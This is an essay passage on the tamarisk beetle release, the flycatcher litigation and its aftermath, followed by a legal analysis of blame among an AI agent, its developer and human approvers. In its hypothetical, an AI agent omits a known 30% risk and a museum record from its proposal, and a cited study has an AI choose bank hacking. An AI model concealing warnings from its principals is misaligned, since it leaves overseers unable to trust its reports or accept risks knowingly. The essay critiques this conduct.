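Near Moab, the beetles had defoliated tamarisk along about 20 miles of the Colorado River by 2006 and about 70 miles by the end of 2007. After that, nobody could reasonably assume that they spread slowly. The defoliation around St. George in August 2008 undermined the day-length forecast as well. The next month, USDA learned that beetles had reached the flycatcher's critical habitat, the areas the government had designated as essential to the bird. At a conference about five months later, it heard that beetles had adapted and were breeding as far south as the 32nd parallel.

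Officials could no longer rely on the forecast, however reasonable it had been in 2005. Their conduct from then on should be judged by how they responded to the new information.

In December 2008, the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, gave notice that it would sue. It claimed in *Imported Beetle Threatens Endangered Songbird's Survival* (2008) that no organised programme was tracking the beetles and that APHIS had done nothing to replace the lost habitat. The group said it strongly supported eradicating tamarisk but objected to the failed safeguards. It sued with a local Audubon society in March 2009. In May, APHIS asked the Fish and Wildlife Service to reopen consultation, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said the case would be dismissed, which settled the immediate dispute without a ruling on fault.

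In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Agriculture Department Forced to Re-examine Tamarisk Leaf-eating Beetle Program* (2009), the plaintiffs also claimed that APHIS had "orchestrated" the St. George release. The US District Court for the District of Nevada later attributed the release to state and local officials in Utah. A USDA employee had given a talk on the beetles' benefits, and the two sides disputed whether he had encouraged people to get around the federal rules or merely explained them.

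APHIS ended the programme in June 2010, 21 months after USDA learned that beetles had reached the bird's critical habitat. It cancelled the release permits and discouraged people from moving beetles. PEER, a campaign group, complained that USDA was threatening to prosecute its partners for something it had promoted weeks earlier.

Ending the releases was sensible, but it could not stop beetles that were already breeding across the West. APHIS considered eradication and judged it too expensive, unlikely to work and likely to harm other species. If that was right, the main remaining task was to help the flycatcher find somewhere else to nest.

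### What the court decided

The Center for Biological Diversity and its allies sued again in September 2013 and lost on four of their five claims. The US District Court for the District of Nevada held that USDA had not broken its duty to avoid jeopardising the bird. USDA had ended the programme when it learned of the danger, and state and local action had brought the beetles into the bird's habitat. The court also found that USDA had consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service adequately, had not broken its promises to repair damage and did not have to update its environmental studies.

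The plaintiffs won under section 7(a)(1) of the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to carry out programmes to conserve endangered species. USDA argued that the beetle programme was meant to help the flycatcher by bringing back native trees, and that cancelling harmful permits was a form of conservation. The judge rejected both arguments because USDA could not rely on a programme it had ended, and cancelling permits did nothing to reverse the damage the beetles were still doing.

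The court therefore found that USDA had failed to carry out a continuing duty to conserve the bird. It did not find that the release was reckless, or even negligent. It noted that when USDA issued the permit for the Delta site, "exhaustive research" had led the agency to believe the beetles would not harm the flycatcher. USDA's four wins don't prove that it took reasonable care either, since courts defer to agencies.

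USDA's victory on the promises shows how narrow a promise can be. In 2005, APHIS committed to repairing damage at the programme's own sites, all north of the 37th parallel, if monitoring showed a need. The plaintiffs could not show that APHIS had broken this commitment, but it did not cover the rivers where flycatchers were losing their nesting habitat.

In June 2018, the *Remedial Order* of the US District Court for the District of Nevada gave USDA 15 months to develop a conservation programme and required progress reports every six months. The judge left the choice of measures to USDA but ordered it to consider paying for mass planting of willows and cottonwoods, mapping the vegetation and keeping a central record of the beetles' spread. He cited the defendants' "longstanding failure to comply" with section 7(a)(1).

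APHIS's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Conservation Program* (2019) sets out the response, which includes funding habitat projects and monitoring the beetles' effects. APHIS said that it can't make anyone change how they use land or water, and that people were still moving beetles within some states. The programme came 11 years after USDA learned that the beetles had reached critical habitat. That delay is the strongest evidence of fault after the release, because USDA already knew about the danger and the remaining remedy took years to work.

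### What happened to the flycatcher

The effects depended heavily on whether the birds had other trees nearby. McLeod compares two places on the Virgin River.

| Young raised per female | St. George, Utah | Mormon Mesa, Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Year when defoliation came too late to affect most nests | 2.1 (2008) | 1.3 (2011) |
| First year of defoliation during nesting | 0.2 (2009) | 0.6 (2012) |
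| Following year | 1.3 (2010) | 0.14 (2013) |

At St. George, most of the birds moved into willows in 2010, including a stand planted after a 2005 flood. The birds at Mormon Mesa had nowhere suitable to go. Two years of defoliation had caused 84% of the tamarisk there to die back, and in 2013 seven females raised only one chick in total. In 2015, surveyors found only two breeding males.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher (Empidonax traillii extimus) 5-Year Status Review* (2025) reports that the beetles now occur across the bird's breeding range, except perhaps in coastal California. Surveyors found no flycatcher territories on the lower Colorado River below Hoover Dam in 2024. That population had peaked at about 30 territories in 2004 and was shrinking before the beetles arrived. Fire and river management also harmed it. At Elephant Butte Reservoir in New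 Mexico, native trees grew as the water level fell, and the number of territories held steady or increased.

Across the whole range, annual counts from 2011 to 2023 varied between 940 and 1,458 territories. They show no clear collapse, though survey effort changed from year to year. Native trees have not flourished after defoliation, although USDA expected them to.

The largest recent loss came in May 2025, when the Bryce Fire burned 10 miles of tamarisk-dominated forest on the Gila River in Arizona and destroyed nearly all the flycatcher habitat there. Preserves in the area had held 331 flycatcher territories the year before. Beetles had periodically defoliated the area, and the dead leaves and twigs they leave behind can make fires worse, but the review does not establish how much defoliation contributed to this fire.

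Biological control researchers still defend the programme. *Tamarix Biological Control in North America* (2022) calls it beneficial and argues that river managers should include the beetles in restoration plans because the insects will remain. This is reasonable now, but it would have been more useful before the beetles reached the birds' habitat.

### What an AI agent should prepare before a release

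Events at St. George suggest that the best response was to have willows growing before the beetles arrived. About 61% of adult flycatchers on the Virgin River survive each year. If they raised no young, only about 23% (0.61³) would be left after three years. New willows need at least two or three years to become suitable for nesting, even in good conditions. A department that started planting after the first failed nests could therefore lose most of the birds before the trees were ready.

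An AI agent could have worked out when to start from the beetles' rate of spread in the 1998 proposal and an estimate of how fast willows grow. If the beetles travel 20 miles a year, the willows need three years to grow, and approval and planting take another year, the work has to begin while the beetles are still 80 miles away.

More generally, the agent should write down the assumption behind each forecast and the observation that would refute it. For the tamarisk beetle, the list could have looked like this:

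| Assumption | Observation that would refute it | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| People won't move the beetles | Beetles released outside the programme's own sites | 2004, near Moab |
| The beetles spread slowly | Defoliation many miles from a release within a few years | By 2006, near Moab |
| Day length keeps them in the north | Heavy defoliation south of the 38th parallel | August 2008, at St. George |
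| Native trees replace the tamarisk as it declines | No new willows several years after defoliation | By 2016, at Mormon Mesa |

Someone then has to check for these observations often enough to find them in time. Waiting for defoliation south of the 38th parallel would have been a poor way to monitor the day-length assumption, because by then the beetles could already have reached the birds. Collecting beetles from the southernmost colonies every year or two and retesting them in the laboratory might have given an earlier warning. The agent should also set an expiry date for any forecast that depends on a trait that can evolve, and nobody should rely on the forecast after that date without a new test.

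The response has to be realistic too. USDA's early plan was to spray insecticide in the "very improbable" event that the beetles needed controlling. McLeod points out that the plan did not account for the possibility that the beetles might have spread too far to spray by the time anyone noticed the problem. A usable plan would state what triggers the response, who carries it out and where the money comes from, and cover everywhere the organism could go.

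The agent might assume that the fly's larvae can't complete their development on the native vine. A fly emerging from a native vine leaf would refute this. The department could collect leaves near the release sites each summer and keep them in jars to see whether any flies emerge. It could also store seed from the native vine before the release and agree in advance to stop moving flies to new sites as soon as one emerged. If the department plans to retire the agent after the recommendation, the proposal has to assign this work to someone else.

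If the agent stays on to monitor the release, an investigator should judge its conduct in each season separately. Suppose a fly emerges from the leaf of a native plant in the second summer. An agent that never arranged for anyone to collect leaves was negligent, even if its original recommendation was sound. An agent that recorded the fly, understood its significance and still recommended sending another 5,000 flies to the next river was reckless about any harm those flies caused.

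## Dividing responsibility among the AI, its developer and the people who approve

If the fly agent was reckless, someone else still has to take responsibility for the harm to the native vine, because the agent owns nothing that could pay for replanting and no court can fine or imprison it. An investigator therefore has to answer three questions separately: whether the agent acted recklessly, whether a person or company was at fault, and who should pay.

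An agent can be at fault even when the people who approved its proposal are not. Suppose the agent found the 1987 museum note, put the chance of losing the native vine at 30%, and left both out of its proposal. Two entomologists and a permitting official read the proposal, which called the fly safe, and approved it. The agent was reckless, but the reviewers didn't know about the risk and may have been careful. The state downstream still lost its vines, although it had not approved the proposal.

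### Whether the AI's awareness counts in law

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) summarises the critics' case that an AI "person" would be a convenient shield for its builders and might own only what they had given it. The harder question is what to do with the agent's knowledge if the agent can't be responsible.

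One answer is that only people can be at fault. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) also holds that an AI can't have criminal intent, and looks to users and developers instead. On this view, the agent's 30% estimate is just a document, and fault depends on whether somebody should have read it. This avoids pretending that machines have minds. But if everybody was careful, nobody is at fault for a risk that the agent had explicitly recorded. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

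Gervais and Nay think this view misunderstands intent, which in law is a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, and a court once held a man to the sale of his farm although he insisted he had signed as a joke. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, depending on five factors: how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The court would then attribute the conduct to the people or organisation behind the system.

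Mukherjee and Chang use the AI as evidence about people. The goals developers gave it are evidence of their intent, its predictions are evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. A developer could hardly call a harm unforeseeable if its own product had predicted it. Mukherjee and Chang compare an AI's logged warnings to a carmaker's internal safety analyses, which courts have long accepted as proof of what the company knew.

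The fly case exposes a weakness in each proposal. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a civil court could attribute the agent's conduct to the department that deployed it, even though no official knew of the museum note, so the downstream state would have someone to claim from. For criminal recklessness, Gervais and Nay look at the decision to deploy the system and whether the deployer knew it might behave dangerously. But almost everyone who uses AI knows it can behave unpredictably. If that were enough, every deployment that went wrong would be reckless, the same problem that Abungu's broad categories of harm cause outside the duty stage. A fairer test would require knowledge of a specific danger, such as from trial results showing that the agent drops warnings during long tasks. The 2026 investigations of Claude models will make it harder for developers to claim they had never heard of such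 behaviour.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that the agent's estimate is weak evidence of what the developer could have foreseen, because the agent wrote it during the department's project, two years after the developer built the agent. It is much stronger evidence of what the department could have foreseen, since the department held the log for months before the release and could have asked for a list of every warning the agent had found. The log shows only what officials could have known, so it supports a finding of negligence against them but not recklessness.

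Mukherjee and Chang also argue that a developer who trains a model on documents describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of that risk. They leave the limits of this principle to the courts. Those limits need to be tight, because otherwise the developer would be treated as knowing about every obscure host record in print.

### What an organisation knows

Courts already had to decide what a company knows when different employees hold different pieces of the information. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to add the pieces together. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, extends the idea to organisations whose AI systems can find or produce information. Each procedure for establishing a fact gets a score:

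score = (1 − total error) / (1 + time needed / reference time)

The total error covers the chances that the search misses the fact, that the AI misstates it, and that the final check fails. The organisation's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure. A court would set the threshold above which the organisation counts as knowing the fact.

Suppose the department wants to find out whether the fly has ever fed on a relative of the native vine, and the reference time is a 40-hour working week. An AI search takes an hour, with error rates of 10%, 5% and 2% at the three stages. Its score is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 / (1 + 1/40), or about 0.82. A search by hand avoids the AI's misstatements but takes four weeks, so it scores only about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.7, the department would count as knowing about the museum note if it owned the AI system, but not if it relied on people.

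Perrier uses these scores to separate several states of mind.

| State | Perrier's definition, in outline | The department and the fly |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | It ran a reliable procedure that established the fact | The search found the museum note |
| Constructive knowledge | It had a quick, reliable procedure and should have run it | Nobody ran the search |
| Wilful blindness | It suspected the fact and deliberately avoided an easy check | A manager told staff not to search until the permit arrived |
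| Recklessness | It relied on a system it knew to be unreliable, or on an untested one when the stakes were high | Trials had shown that the agent missed a third of known host records |
| Negligence | It failed to maintain the systems that a careful organisation would have | It had no way of checking the agent's claims |

Perrier's formula gives slow tests very low scores when the reference time is short. With a reference time of one week, a host-range test that takes a year scores about 0.02, even if it is 90% reliable. A department could use that score to argue that it had no realistic way of knowing. Choosing a reference time that suits the decision solves this problem. For a permanent release, two years would be reasonable, and the same test would score 0.6.

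The definition of actual knowledge is also harsh in the case of the concealed note. The agent found the note in its search, so the department arguably "knew" about it even though no human there had read it. That may be a fair basis for making the department pay, but it would be a poor one for calling its officials reckless, because it would treat an official who never received a warning the same as one who hid it.

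### Who chose the goal and who chose the means

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) borrows tests that courts apply to people. The control test separates employees from independent contractors. An employer who directs how an employee works is generally liable for the employee's carelessness on the job, while a client who orders only a result is generally not liable for the contractor's. Courts also look at authorisation, meaning whether the harmful step was part of what the person had agreed to.

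In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had chosen the goal but not the means, so Yao would not automatically hold him responsible. Liability could shift to whoever supplied an agent that could promise so much money without a spending limit or a request for confirmation.

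Gervais and Nay argue that people who give an agent more discretion take on more of the risk. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but the two positions can both hold because they mostly concern different disputes. Gervais and Nay's rule protects outsiders, so the downstream state could claim from the department without working out which part of the agent failed. Yao's test would then help settle how much the department could recover from the developer.

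The company that made the model may also be the wrong one to hold responsible. The maker of a general-purpose model might never have heard of the fly, while another firm might have connected the model to the scientific literature, written its instructions and sold it to agriculture departments. That second firm would have decided whether the agent had to report every warning it found. Under California's AB 316, neither company could defend itself merely by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, because the law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

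### How people divide the blame

Judges and jurors bring their own intuitions to these disputes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested such intuitions in five online studies, each of which recruited between 50 and 160 participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. Other versions of the story changed who chose the goal and the means.

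| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | about 25 |

The fly case resembles two of these stories. The department set the goal and the agent chose the fly, which suggests blaming the agent more. But the agent recommended an act that people carried out, which suggests blaming the people. The second comparison is weaker, because the human hacker knew that hacking was wrong, while the officials thought the fly was safe. A lawyer could still influence a jury by describing the case as "the department asked and the AI chose the fly" or as "the AI advised and the department released the fly".

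Two further results suggest that blame may not closely follow conduct. When the story also included a developer, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI about as severely as before. They also judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored a warning from its own security tests or had never run the tests. The law treats these failures differently, since the first looks reckless and the second negligent. However, the user's instructions also differed between the two versions, which makes the comparison less reliable.

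When the researchers in the last study described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A department might likewise seem less responsible if its lawyers described the fly agent as a separate drafter, retriever and validator. The participants were all from Britain or the United States and judged a fictional bank theft, so the exact numbers may not apply to a case about a dead vine.

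### When approval shifts responsibility

Officials, not agents, have the authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf. Suppose the agent had put the museum note on the first page, stated its 30% estimate and recommended a host-range test, and the department had still released the fly untested to save a year. The agent would have done its job, and the department would have been reckless. Yao discusses a similar rule in American drug law. A manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor can satisfy its duty to warn the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risk.

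If the agent had disclosed the note but still urged an immediate release, the officials' approval would shift less of the responsibility. The officials would be at fault for accepting an unjustifiable risk, but the agent would still have been reckless to recommend it, even with the note disclosed. The department's approval also doesn't bind the downstream state, which never chose the department to decide for it.

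**Omitted warnings.** Officials can't accept a risk that nobody has told them about. Because the agent left out the museum note, they approved a fly described as safe without knowing it had a 30% chance of destroying a native plant. Criminal law has a comparable principle for what Krook calls innocent agents, people who unknowingly carry out part of a crime. It would plainly cover a technician who opened the boxes of flies. It applies less clearly to the entomologists, because the department asked them to look for problems. If the proposal contained no host-range test on the native vine, they should have noticed that even without the note.

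**Overstated confidence.** In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. Yao would divide responsibility according to what the system showed its users. If it presented invented cases as retrieved ones, without sources or warnings, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified and included an instruction to check a legal database, the lawyers would bear most of the fault. For the fly, "safe for native vines" should therefore protect the developer less than "no test on the native vine; one unconfirmed feeding record". A footer on every page warning that AI makes mistakes should provide almost no protection, because it doesn't help a reviewer decide which of 300 claims to check.

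Suppose the officials have ten working days to review a proposal based on several hundred papers in six languages. They would be unable to check it properly, so their signatures would show that they followed the procedure but would be little evidence that the fly was safe. If all three reviewers read only the agent's summary, their three approvals amount to one weak check. Developers may still argue that a person should have caught the mistake. Rane describes Tesla making this argument about a driver who was using its Autopilot system before a fatal crash, and a jury did not accept that it cleared the company.

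Reviewers who can't check a proposal can still ask for test results, bring in a specialist or refuse to sign. An official who approves a permanent release without understanding the evidence may be negligent, but the agent's omission is no less serious. When more than one party is at fault, courts can divide the damages among them by percentage.

A regulator's permit deserves similar treatment. In American product law, compliance with a safety regulation is relevant to whether a product is defective but doesn't settle the matter. A permit would be good evidence that the release was reasonable if the regulator had seen the museum note before granting it, but not if the regulator had relied on the agent's incomplete file.

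### Strict liability and the reasons not to look

The developer could have learned more than any official about how its agent fails. It could have run the agent on thousands of trial proposals, each with a warning hidden in the sources, and counted how often the warning appeared in the final proposal. Rane calls it a paradox that the parties best placed to foresee AI harms currently have the least incentive to look for them. Testing costs money, and a bad result could later help prove that the developer knew of the risk.

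Outsiders can't easily find out how an agent chooses its proposals. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolf photographs it was trained on had snowy backgrounds. An agent could similarly seem good at choosing safe insects when it was only counting the favourable papers about each one. A permitting official who saw only its successful proposals would have no way to tell which it was doing.

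Operational Agency could make this problem worse. If an agent's logged predictions are strong evidence against its developer, the developer benefits when the agent logs fewer. Yao and Gervais and Nay sensibly propose letting courts assume the worst about a party that controlled the system and can't produce its records. That doesn't help when the developer never ran a test that nobody else knew was possible.

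Strict liability would change the incentive, because the developer would have to pay for the harm even if no one could show that it had been careless. Rane sees strict product liability as one of the law's established responses to unequal knowledge, since manufacturers know more about defects than their customers do. Krook proposes strict liability for AI developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk, and for users when the risks are commonly known.

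In the island release, the insect still had a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 million loss after a sound host-range test, an expected loss of $500,000. Suppose only the developer knows about an extra check on its agent that costs $100,000 and would cut the chance to 0.2%. Under a negligence rule, nobody can blame the developer for omitting a check they have never heard of, so the developer saves $100,000 by skipping it. Under strict liability, the check reduces the developer's expected payments by $300,000, so the developer runs it.

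That works only if the developer can pay. A developer with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the check is worth only $60,000 to it, less than the check costs. Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance or pooled compensation funds for AI systems. An insurer that had to cover the full loss would have a reason to insist on the check. The department should arrange the coverage before the release, because the developer may no longer exist when the damage appears seven years later.

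Strict liability could also stop good releases. The island gains about $3.5 million from a release after a clean test, but most of that goes to ranchers. A developer that earned a $250,000 fee would refuse the work if it had to spend $100,000 on the check and still faced $200,000 in expected claims. To make the work worthwhile, the developer could raise its price, or the government could take on part of the liability. The gap between the public benefit and the developer's earnings is greater for a non-profit developing a gene drive against malaria, because the non-profit earns nothing from the lives it saves.

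Making the developer pay for everything would weaken the department's reasons to be careful, because the department decides whether to pay for host-range tests, how many flies to release and whether to monitor them. A better division would make the developer strictly liable for failures of the agent, such as a concealed warning, and the department strictly liable for the remaining risk of a release it chose to make. The downstream state could claim the full cost from the department, which would then recover the developer's share. The law would also have to let someone claim the cost of restoring a wild plant that nobody owns, since otherwise the developer and the department would expect to pay nothing for destroying it.
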